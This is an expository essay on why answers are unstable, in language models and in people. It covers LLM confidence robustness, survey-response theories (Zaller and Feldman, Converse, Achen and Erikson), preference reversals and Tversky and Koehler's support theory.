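Asking for the likelihoods first changed the posteriors in all three groups. The effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people, on a scale where 1 means that every answer in one order exceeds every answer in the other. This scale measures how consistent a shift is and is only a weak guide to its size. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when the likelihoods came first, and the median was 95% when they came last.

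The change also made the answers more coherent. The models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person who has performed surgery is the doctor is

P(surgery | doctor) × prior / [P(surgery | doctor) × prior + P(surgery | nurse) × (1 − prior)]

If P(surgery | nurse) is zero, this equals 1 for any nonzero prior. Claude had already written that nurses don't perform surgery, and its answer follows from that. In a second experiment, about pilots and flight attendants, the order of the questions again changed both models' answers but had no such effect on 348 people. The models' resemblance to people therefore depends on the task.

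### Confidence under rephrased prompts

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tests whether confidence in an answer survives a change of wording, using 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families. It defines three measures:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the instruction is reworded but the answer keeps its meaning.
- **Stability** is the same calculation for differently worded answers that mean the same thing, with the prompt held fixed.
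- **Sensitivity** is how far the confidence gap between answers with different meanings departs from the gap between equivalent answers.

The table gives averages over the 11 models on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
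| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state after the answer | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Classifier reading the internal state after the question only | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A robustness of 0.93 means that confidence typically varies by about 7 points between prompts. The scores look high partly because the lowest possible score is 0.5, which occurs when confidence is 0 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half. Verbalized confidence was the most robust method in the table but also the worst calibrated. The classifier that uses only the question had the lowest calibration error, but it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question.

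The test was also mild. The rewordings changed only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", not the question itself. The robustness measure excluded rewordings that changed the meaning of the model's answer, which were about 36% of the prompts on PopQA. The test also did not cover confidence based on repeated sampling, where Matta and colleagues found much larger shifts between paraphrases.

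A method can be well calibrated and still unstable because calibration concerns averages over many questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of history questions and 50% of science questions right, and a test has equal numbers of each. With one prompt, it reports 70% confidence in every answer. With another, it reports 90% for history and 50% for science. Both sets of reports are perfectly calibrated, yet the confidence in every answer differs by 20 points between the two prompts.

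Average accuracy can hide instability in the same way. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on tasks including law, medicine and finance. It reports moderate average accuracy but almost no consistency across framings and phrasings.

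## Do people hold an opinion before they are asked?

People's answers to polls change with the wording and order of the questions, and often change when interviewers repeat the same question. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption, held by most readers of polls, that people already have opinions and report them when asked. In January and June 1980, the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey, asked the same people about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

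Alternatively, people may put an opinion together when someone asks for it, using whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed attitude. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions.

### Answers as samples of considerations

The theory's basic unit is the consideration, meaning any reason for favouring one side of an issue. Someone who thinks of waste at the Pentagon while answering a question about defence spending has a consideration against spending more. There are three axioms:

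- **Ambivalence.** Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
- **Response.** People answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment.
- **Accessibility.** Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, and those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to.

The average may cover only one consideration. In a telephone interview that moves quickly from topic to topic, many people will think of a single consideration and base their answer on it.

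Suppose an interviewer asks a woman whether the government should provide more services. She has six considerations in favour and four against. Three come to mind at random, and she says yes if at least two of them are in favour. There are 120 ways to draw three considerations from ten. All three are in favour in 20 of these, and exactly two are in 60, so the chance that she says yes is 80/120, or 67%. If the interviewer asks again next month and she draws afresh from the same ten considerations, the chance that her two answers differ is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44%.

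Now suppose the interviewer first asks about taxes, which makes each consideration against more services twice as likely to come to mind as each one in favour. The six considerations in favour each have a weight of 1 and the four against each have a weight of 2, for a total of 14. Her first thought is in favour with probability 6/14. If it is, her second is in favour with probability 5/13, and so on. The table shows every sequence of thoughts that leads to a yes.

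| Order of thoughts | No earlier question | After a question about taxes |
|---|---|---|
| for, for, for | 0.167 | 0.055 |
| for, for, against | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| for, against, for | 0.167 | 0.120 |
| against, for, for | 0.167 | 0.130 |
| Chance of a yes | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The tax question has made a no more likely than a yes without giving her a single new reason.

Someone with nine considerations in favour and one against would say yes in both cases, because at most one of any three considerations can be against. The theory therefore predicts that question order mainly affects people who are torn. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1989 study by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues that found this pattern. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important, question order shifted answers by 19 percentage points on average, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence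 spending. It did not affect other people's answers.

The answer also depends on how many considerations come to mind. If the woman thought of five instead of three, her chance of saying yes would rise from 67% to 74%, and if she thought of all ten, she would always say yes. People who follow politics have more considerations at hand, so their answers should be steadier. Early research didn't find this, but later studies that measured political knowledge with factual tests did.

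### Evidence from the 1987 pilot study

Zaller and Feldman used a pilot survey for the National Election Studies to find out what people have in mind when they answer. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May 1987 and reached 360 of them again in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should provide more services, and whether it should make special efforts to help Black Americans.

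Half the sample answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half got "stop-and-think" probes. The interviewer read the question but, before taking an answer, asked what came to mind about each of its main ideas, such as the government ensuring a good standard of living and people getting ahead on their own, then read the question again and took the answer. Coders later judged which side each remark favoured.

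Over the two interviews, 63 to 71% of the stop-and-think group made remarks on both sides, depending on the issue. When Zaller and Feldman also counted comments such as "that's a tough question", about 75% showed some ambivalence. In the group that described their thoughts after answering, the figure was 36 to 48%. The true extent of ambivalence is uncertain. Asking about both halves of an issue invites remarks on both sides. In an earlier report on the same data, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), Zaller and Feldman said they couldn't distinguish people who were deeply torn from people who mentioned several ideas because someone had invited them to talk. But people who have just given an answer mostly recall what led to it, so the lower figure probably misses some conflict.

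If the theory is right, people with considerations on both sides should change their answers more often. Zaller and Feldman measured how one-sided each person's remarks were across both interviews:

consistency = |liberal remarks − conservative remarks| / (liberal + conservative + ambivalent remarks)

A score of 0 means the remarks were evenly divided, and a score of 1 means they all favoured the same side. The table pools the three issues and shows how often people gave the same answer in May and June.

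| Consistency of remarks | Described thoughts after answering | Described thoughts before answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 58% |
| 0.01 to 0.50 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.51 to 0.99 | 78% | 79% |
| 1 | 92% | 83% |

The theory predicts a range from 50% for evenly divided people to 100% for wholly consistent ones. The observed figures fit well at the bottom of the range, though only 25 cases in one column and 44 in the other support this. They fall short at the top, which Zaller and Feldman attribute mostly to coding errors. Coders disagreed about 10 to 15% of cases.

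The pattern in the middle column may be partly circular. People who have just answered tend to mention reasons for that answer, so anyone who switches sides will probably give reasons for one side in May and for the other in June. The last column is better evidence because the remarks came before the answers, and the relationship is weaker in that column.

How consistent people were within a single interview predicted almost nothing about whether their answers would later change. In May, one teacher called for more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once people see a question in one light, they stop looking for considerations on the other side. This explanation fits the theory, but it also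 means nobody could have identified the teacher as ambivalent from one interview.

The data give less support to the idea that people average their thoughts. If they do, a tally of their remarks in May should predict their June answer better than their May answer does, because the tally records how one-sided their thoughts were. In their 1987 report, Zaller and Feldman found that the May answer was the better predictor. For people who described their thoughts after answering, the tally added nothing statistically significant in five of six tests. Zaller and Feldman tentatively concluded that one dominant thought usually settles the answer. The 1992 theory allows for this by treating it as an average of one thought.

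Stopping to think did not make answers more stable, although it was predicted to do so by bringing more considerations to mind. Among people who knew little about politics, the correlation between May and June answers on job guarantees was 0.45 in the stop-and-think group and 0.68 in the other group. The comparison is flawed because only the other group heard an explicit option to express no interest. Of its less informed members, 38% gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the stop-and-think group, so its remaining answers came from more opinionated people. But experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues also found that asking people to explain their attitudes makes their reports less reliable. Wilson argues that people asked for reasons think of what they can put into words and neglect their feelings. If so, more thought helps only when it brings up a representative sample of considerations.

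### Interpretation and response format

Bringing reasons to mind is only one way context can affect an answer. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine them into a judgment, and fit that judgment to the available answers. Zaller and Feldman's axioms mainly cover the middle two stages.

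In an experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress, earlier questions affected how people interpreted a later one. When the question about the bill came straight after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% of people favoured it, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions and 8.8% when the inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. People apparently inferred from the block of questions that the bill was meant to fight inflation. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue, as expected if people had been using the earlier questions to work out what it meant.

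The form of the answer matters as well. In research on decisions, the best-known example is the preference reversal, which Slovic (1995) reviews in *The Construction of Preference*. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
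| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

Like incoherent credences, such preferences can cost people money. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but will buy or sell the safer bet for 8 chips and the long shot for 12. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8, leaving her 4 chips poorer. Lichtenstein and Slovic turned some people into "money pumps" this way.

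The usual explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little, whereas people choosing between bets give more weight to the odds. A later experiment recorded what people looked at on a screen. Those who reversed their preferences spent a greater share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. So asking for a price seems to make some information more prominent, as an earlier question can.

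Random noise alone does not explain preference reversals. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a student who chose between two bets three times and preferred the safer one each time. He also priced each bet three times, valuing the safer one at 400 points every time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. His prices consistently ranked the riskier bet higher, even though he always chose the safer one.

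The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings. They tested objections such as weak incentives and the possibility that people behave differently when psychologists run the experiment, but the preference reversals persisted. Later experiments eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to be consistent, but that doesn't show that they had a consistent preference from the start.

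### The case for stored opinions

Some opinions probably exist before anyone asks. Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued in 1986 that people often update an overall evaluation as information arrives, store the result and retrieve it later. Milton Lodge and colleagues applied this idea to political candidates in 1989. A voter might remember disliking a senator but not the speeches that caused the dislike, so the reasons people can recall may not match their opinions.

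Zaller and Feldman reply that remarks and answers did match in their survey. The correlation between them in the same interview averaged about 0.4 when the remarks came first and 0.7 when they came afterwards. This doesn't settle whether people had stored opinions, because someone who retrieves a stored opinion can easily produce reasons to go with it. Zaller and Feldman also reply, more convincingly, that the evidence for stored evaluations came from judgments of people, not policies, and that surveys ask about too many obscure policies for anyone to keep an up-to-date evaluation of each. A voter can have a settled dislike of a senator without having a settled view on the level of government services.

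People also have firm views on some policies. In the theory, a firm or "crystallised" attitude is one based on many considerations that support the same side. This explains why people who often think about an issue tend to give steadier answers. But the explanation would be circular if researchers inferred the considerations from the answers, because every stable answer would then count as evidence that the considerations agree, and every unstable one as evidence that they conflict. The theory needs a separate measure of considerations, which is why the pilot study matters despite its flaws.

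Twenty years later, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reassessed a book in which he had developed the theory further. He still thought its core was sound but wrote that he had understated opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and that surveys may miss. In 1963, for example, President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls didn't show that voters felt so strongly, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. An opinion can influence what people do even if ordinary survey questions don't reveal it.

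Zaller cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters adopt their party's positions during campaigns but then give those positions little weight when they vote. In two experiments, researchers paid people for correct answers to factual questions about matters such as the economy. Payment considerably narrowed the gap between the answers of the two parties' supporters, which suggests that some of the original answers expressed party loyalty more than belief. Zaller concedes that his theory did not fully explain why survey answers vary so much.

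### What this implies about belief

If Zaller and Feldman are broadly right, an unstable answer doesn't show that a person has no real view. The woman in the example has a stable set of considerations that leans towards more services, and her answers vary around that leaning. Achen (1975) instead blamed inconsistent answers on vague questions. In their 1987 report, Zaller and Feldman note that the average of a person's considerations would be statistically indistinguishable from the "true attitude" in measurement-error theories like his. The two accounts differ over whether that average is an opinion the person already holds or only a summary of separate, possibly conflicting reasons.

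Averaging several considerations makes a person's answers more one-sided than the considerations themselves. In the example, 60% of the considerations favour more services, but 67% of the answers do. If eight of the ten considerations were in favour and she still drew three, 93% of her answers would be yes. To infer the balance of considerations from how often she says yes, an observer also needs to know how many considerations go into each answer.

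A language model might work in a similar way. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, would hold the considerations, and the prompt would determine which of them influence a particular reply. The model would then have a stable basis for its answers but no single stable answer. This is a hypothesis, and evidence about people cannot confirm it. The comparison is also inexact, because a person's thoughts vary from one occasion to the next, while a model's replies to the same prompt vary only through the random choice of tokens. It is closer when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because each reason it happens to produce can influence what follows.

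Researchers could test the hypothesis much as Zaller and Feldman tested theirs. They could collect a model's reasons for and against many claims under varied prompts, then check whether evenly balanced reasons predict which answers change under new prompts. A reminder of one side's case should move those answers most, while scrambled letters should hardly move them. Misspellings alone caused a 23-point shift in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that considerations won't explain every change.

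## Is there a stable attitude beneath unstable answers?

Zaller and Feldman's theory competes with an older, harsher explanation of unstable answers, that many people have no attitude to report. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, reached this conclusion from a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center had asked a sample of Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping coins.

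The correlations between interviews were low, and they hardly fell as the interval grew. A person's 1956 answer predicted the 1960 answer about as well as the 1958 answer did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been lower over four years than over two. For example, a simple process of change that produced a correlation of 0.45 over each two-year interval should produce one of about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20, over four years.

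### Converse's nonattitudes

In Converse's "black and white" model, some people have an opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random. Suppose that 300 people in 1,000 have fixed opinions and the other 700 choose between two sides by flipping a coin. If everyone is asked twice, half of the 700 will repeat their answer by chance, so 650 people, or 13 in 20, will take the same side both times.

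Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be a coin-flipper, so in this group the second and third answers should be unrelated. The people who didn't switch are a mixture of 300 with real opinions and 350 coin-flippers who gave the same answer twice by chance, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be 300/650, or 0.46.

Converse tested this on a question about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. He thought this question was the most likely to fit the model, because it was remote from most people's lives and little had happened in those years to change an informed person's mind. The model predicted correlations of 0.00 and 0.47 for the two groups, and he found 0.004 and 0.49. Other questions fitted less well, with correlations such as 0.07 and 0.35, and Converse supposed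 that a small third group had really changed their minds. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing.

He also answered the objection that the questions were bad by looking at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much steadier, nearly as steady as party loyalty, so the question seemed to work for people who cared about the issue.

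People do give opinions they would rather not give. *Nonattitudes*, Smith's (1981) review of the debate, describes an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey. When interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know, compared with 22.4% when the question offered "don't know" as an option. In a Gallup poll, 96% had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but a quarter didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time. These results make hidden nonattitudes plausible, though a person can have a sincere view on budgets in general without knowing whether the current one is balanced.

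### True attitude plus error

Achen and Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, reanalysed the same panel and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from a model that psychologists use for test scores:

answer = true attitude + error

The reliability of a question is the share of the variance in its answers that comes from true attitudes. One interview can't separate the two parts, but three can, under some assumptions. The simplest version, published by the sociologist David Heise in 1969, needs these:

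- Errors average zero and have nothing to do with true attitudes or with errors in other interviews.
- The reliability, ρ, is the same in every interview.
- Change in true attitudes between the second and third interviews doesn't depend on how people reached their second position.

Let s₁₂ be the correlation between true attitudes in the first and second interviews, and r₁₂ the correlation between the answers. Errors increase the spread of answers without making them agree any better across interviews, so each observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the reliability. By the third assumption, the true correlation over the whole period is s₁₂ × s₂₃. Therefore

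r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ = ρ

If r₁₂ = r₂₃ = 0.45 and r₁₃ = 0.42, the reliability is 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.42, or about 0.48, so slightly more than half of the variance in the answers is error. The true correlation between the first and third interviews is 0.42 / 0.48, or about 0.87. Error lowers the correlation between any two interviews by the same factor however far apart they are, whereas real change accumulates over time. Low correlations that hardly fall as the interval grows therefore point to a lot of error and little change.

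Erikson's own estimates for the panel, from a related method, averaged 0.87 for one two-year interval and 0.97 for the other, which multiply to 0.84 over four years. Attitudes that stable can still change in the long run. If every four-year period were alike, the correlation over 32 years would be 0.84 to the eighth power, or 0.25.

The second assumption looks the most vulnerable. If reliability varies, the formula gives the reliability of the middle interview only, and unusually noisy answers in 1958 would make attitudes look more stable than they were. The answers could have been noisier that year because there was no presidential election to focus people's attention. Erikson checked by predicting answers from age, race, religion, education, occupation and region. Noisier answers should be harder to predict, but on average the 1958 answers were the easiest to predict.

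The formula estimates the amount of error, not its source. Achen blamed vague questions, mainly because the size of a person's errors had little to do with the person's characteristics. Erikson found that politically sophisticated people made, if anything, slightly larger errors than unsophisticated people. If the errors came from people who had no opinion, the unsophisticated should have made much larger ones. But three answers per person give a poor estimate of how erratic that person is, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

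### Two models, the same three interviews

A population in which everybody has an attitude can produce the same figures that Converse successfully predicted, so his result is weaker evidence against Achen and Erikson than it seems. Suppose that half of the people lean towards one side, half towards the other, and everyone answers in line with their leaning 77.4% of the time. The table compares this population with the one made up of 300 people with fixed opinions and 700 coin-flippers.

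| | Fixed opinions and coin-flippers | Everyone has a leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in first two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Correlation of second and third answers, people who had switched | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of second and third answers, people who had not | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Two answers for each side in four interviews | 26% | 18% |

When the two sides are equally popular, no analysis of three yes-or-no answers can tell these populations apart. Converse considered whether his random group might be torn between the two sides rather than without an opinion. He called this absurd because he thought the question would have to leave them all evenly torn, with nobody leaning 60% or 80% to one side, but the second population shows that this isn't necessary.

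A fourth interview separates the two models, because people who answer at random are more likely to give two answers on each side. Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi analysed four-wave panels in 2001, and *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites their results as favouring Converse and Zaller over measurement error.

### Averaging over many questions

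Researchers can also reduce error by asking more questions. Suppose that k questions all reflect one attitude, that their errors are independent, and that any two of them correlate at r. When a researcher adds up the answers, the contribution of the attitude grows k times, so its variance grows k² times. The errors partly cancel, and their variance grows only k times. The reliability of the total is

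k²r / [k²r + k(1 − r)] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable a combined score is from the number of questions and their average correlation. Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.30 have a combined reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. Four would reach 0.63 and 25 would reach 0.91. The combined score estimates what a person thinks, even if the person is wrong, so combining answers this way differs from averaging guesses to get closer to a fact.

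In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged American voters' answers to many questions from one broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The averages became more stable with every question added and could approach the stability of party identification, whose correlation between interviews is typically 0.75 to 0.85. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single questions did, approaching the predictive power of party identification.

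We would expect the improvement in predicting votes if error had been hiding the effect of opinions. Random error in measuring one variable reduces its correlation with another, multiplying it by the square root of the measure's reliability. If economic attitudes correlated with votes at 0.60, a single question with a reliability of 0.48 would show a correlation of only 0.42, and a ten-question average with a reliability of 0.81 would show 0.54. A researcher who relied on the single question would underestimate how much voters care about policy.

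Freeder and colleagues reran part of this analysis on 534 people who had answered the same 25 economic questions in 1992 and 1996. They divided the people into fifths by general political knowledge. The table shows the correlation between the two years.

| Political knowledge | 1 question | 10 questions | 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Second fifth | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
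| Middle fifth | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Highest fifth | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Four of the five groups reached at least 0.70, which supports Ansolabehere and colleagues. However, the stable attitude was a general leaning towards more or less government involvement in the economy. Someone can keep such a leaning for years without having a settled view on public housing.

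### Who stays unstable

Freeder and colleagues argue that earlier tests compared the wrong groups, and that general knowledge of politics matters less than knowing "what goes with what", Converse's phrase for which positions belong to which side. They measured this knowledge by asking people where the parties or candidates stood on each issue. A person counted as knowing only if they placed the more left-wing party or candidate to the left of the other in both interviews.

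In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, people's average answers to four economic questions correlated over time at 0.36 among those who placed the presidential candidates correctly on none of the four issues, and at 0.88 among those who were right on all four. Across six American and British panels, these correlations averaged 0.34 and 0.82. General knowledge made little difference in the 1972 to 1976 panel, where the correlation rose only from 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 in the most knowledgeable. This may be why Achen and Erikson found so little difference between sophisticated and unsophisticated people.

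Averaging answers to more questions hardly helped people who knew none of the positions. If they had stable attitudes behind their noisy answers, averaging should have revealed them.

Correlations can mislead here because they depend on how far apart people's attitudes are. People who know the parties' positions hold more spread-out views on these scales, so the same amount of error would lower their correlations less. But they also changed their answers less in absolute terms. On a seven-point scale, where the average change was 0.76 points, people with four correct placements changed their answers by about 0.32 points less than people with none.

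Averaging answers across issues can also hide real opinions. People who don't know the parties' positions often combine a strong left-wing answer on one issue with a strong right-wing answer on another, so their average looks moderate. An unstable average would not prove that they lacked views on the separate issues. Freeder and colleagues therefore also looked at 38 single questions, and on every one, people who knew the parties' positions gave steadier answers. The gap was smaller on some issues, and even people who didn't know the positions had moderately stable views on abortion.

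Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers across issues. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when he or she knew the parties' positions on it. Because the comparison is within each person, differences in how carefully people generally answer surveys can't explain the result.

People who knew their party's position had more stable views mainly when they agreed with it. On most issues, those who knew the position but disagreed with it had unstable views. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given policy, and that many of these people may have taken their views from their party. The study probably overstates how unstable views are among people who disagree with their party, because Freeder and colleagues judged agreement from the first interview. A loyal Democrat who gave a conservative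 answer by accident would count as disagreeing and would probably go back to a liberal answer the next time. Some of the measured instability would then be ordinary measurement error.

### Noise in the person

The most recent reply, Jenke and King's *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), attributes unstable answers to neither voters' lack of opinions nor vague questions. Jenke and King asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates described by lists of characteristics, then repeated the first pair after several others in the same survey. In an earlier study with this design, none of 9,472 people mentioned noticing the repetition. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer within minutes, which is too soon for a real change of mind to be likely.

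Jenke and King compared four questions from the American National Election Study with versions that the study had rewritten to meet modern standards, and none of the rewrites changed instability significantly. They also tried putting an identical question before both appearances of a pair, so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds each time. This made almost no difference either, which is evidence against the idea that changing considerations cause most of the instability. But the test is narrow, because a list of a candidate's characteristics supplies most of the relevant considerations, whereas a question about government services leaves people to think of their own.

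In other experiments, Jenke and King told people that one of two candidates had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to choose between the same two candidates for four offices. The best strategy is to choose the candidate more likely to be better every time, but 45% of people didn't. Across eight such experiments, about half chose inconsistently.

Many participants may have been matching their choices to the probabilities, a habit psychologists have also found in other animals. Matching lowers accuracy. If one option has a 70% chance of being better, always choosing it is right 70% of the time, while choosing it 70% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Some participants may also have wanted to divide the offices between the candidates, and nobody had anything at stake. Still, the experiments show that an unstable answer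 can come from a stable and explicit degree of belief.

Jenke and King call this variation "intrinsic human stochasticity" and distinguish it from measurement error. The three-wave model does not make this distinction, because any fluctuation that averages out counts as error, whether it comes from the question's wording or the respondent's brain.

### What a stable average leaves open

The true-score model defines a person's true score as the average of the answers they would give over many repetitions, so everyone who answers has one. Erikson points out that "non-attitude" is therefore technically a misnomer, since even Converse's random respondents have an average position. By the same definition, a coin has a true score of one half. Researchers have also fitted models of this kind to language models, but a good fit doesn't by itself show that a language model has beliefs.

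Averaging also keeps any error that all the questions share. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each answer comes from the attitude, 10% from acquiescence (the tendency to agree), and 70% from independent noise. If agreement always favours the same side, the questions correlate at 0.30, and the total of ten questions has a Spearman-Brown reliability of 0.81. But a third of that reliable variance comes from acquiescence, so only 54% of the variance in the total reflects the attitude. Researchers can prevent this by wording half of the questions in the opposite direction. Achen had some of this protection, because a consistent liberal had to agree with one of the panel's two civil rights questions and disagree with the other.

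As with stated confidence, correlations don't detect a bias that shifts everyone equally, so a perfectly reliable question can still have a large framing effect. In Jenke and King's example about abortion, adding the word "baby" to a question might change many answers, but if the word appears both times the question is asked, people will contradict themselves no less often.

A stable average also doesn't show that people retrieve a stored opinion. Freeder and colleagues split the noise in an answer into measurement error, chance variation in which considerations come to mind, and the extra randomness of people who don't know the parties' positions. Averaging over questions reduces all three, so a gain in stability doesn't show which of them was present. People may construct even a perfectly stable answer on the spot. For example, a voter who remembers nothing about housing policy except her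 party's position can work out the same answer in every interview.

The true score also depends on which circumstances a researcher averages over. For the woman with ten considerations about government services, asking about taxes first cut the chance of a yes from 67% to 41%. If she took part in a panel that always asked about taxes first, her true score would be 0.41, and more interviews would only bring the estimate closer to that number. Averaging equally over both questionnaires would give 0.54, which depends on the researcher's choice of questionnaires as well as on the woman's views.

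## Why does describing an event in more detail change its judged probability?

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities.

### Support and unpacking

In the theory, each description has some support, written s, which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. Support can come from data such as the homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how well a student fits the stereotype of an engineer. When someone judges whether A is true rather than B, and exactly one of them must be,

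P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The central assumption is that unpacking an event, which means describing it by listing its parts, raises its support or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a woman judges the probability that a death had a natural cause, and the support is 3 for "a natural cause" and 2 for "an unnatural cause". Her answer is 3/5, or 0.60. If the question instead lists heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, with support of 2, 1.5 and 1, the total for natural causes rises to 4.5. Listing the unnatural causes might raise their support from 2 to 3. The table shows how each change affects her answer.

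| Natural causes | Unnatural causes | Probability of a natural cause |
|---|---|---|
| packed (3) | packed (2) | 0.60 |
| unpacked (4.5) | packed (2) | 0.69 |
| packed (3) | unpacked (3) | 0.50 |
| unpacked (4.5) | unpacked (3) | 0.60 |

The formula also predicts when judged probabilities will sum to 1. With only two possibilities, P(A rather than B) and P(B rather than A) have the same denominator and must sum to 1. With more than two, someone judging one possibility compares it with all the others grouped together, and grouping them reduces their total support. Suppose there are four possibilities, each with a support of 1, and grouping any three halves their total support from 3 to 1.5. Each possibility then gets a probability of 1/2.5, or 0.40, and the four probabilities sum to 1.60. This is called subadditivity because the judged probability of the whole is lower than the sum of the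 judged probabilities of its parts.

### Deaths, diagnoses and college majors

In the best-known experiment, one group put the chance that a random American death had a natural cause at 58% on average. Other participants judged the natural causes separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

Experts do the same. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which added appendicitis and two other diagnoses. "None of the above" got 50% in the short list, but in the longer list the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" got a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis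 fell from 31% to 16%, although both groups had the same information about the patient.

A second experiment gave 52 physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
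| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

When 149 medical students judged the same patient, half of them put his chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78%, and the other half put his chance of dying during it at 21%. These estimates sum to 99%, close to the 100% the theory predicts when there are only two possibilities.

The result for two possibilities helps rule out a conversational explanation. A physician might assume that an outcome is fairly likely because someone asked about it, much as people infer what is normal from a survey's scale. But that reasoning should have inflated the estimates for both "survive" and "die", pushing their total above 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues add that the Tel Aviv physicians knew other physicians were judging different outcomes. The effect also appeared in some non-medical experiments where people knew the researchers had picked the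 outcome at random.

These totals combine answers from different people, but one person's probabilities can also add up to more than 1. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people at Stanford that each of several students was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants judged the probability of each major from one course the student had taken. Only seven participants had totals of 1 or less.

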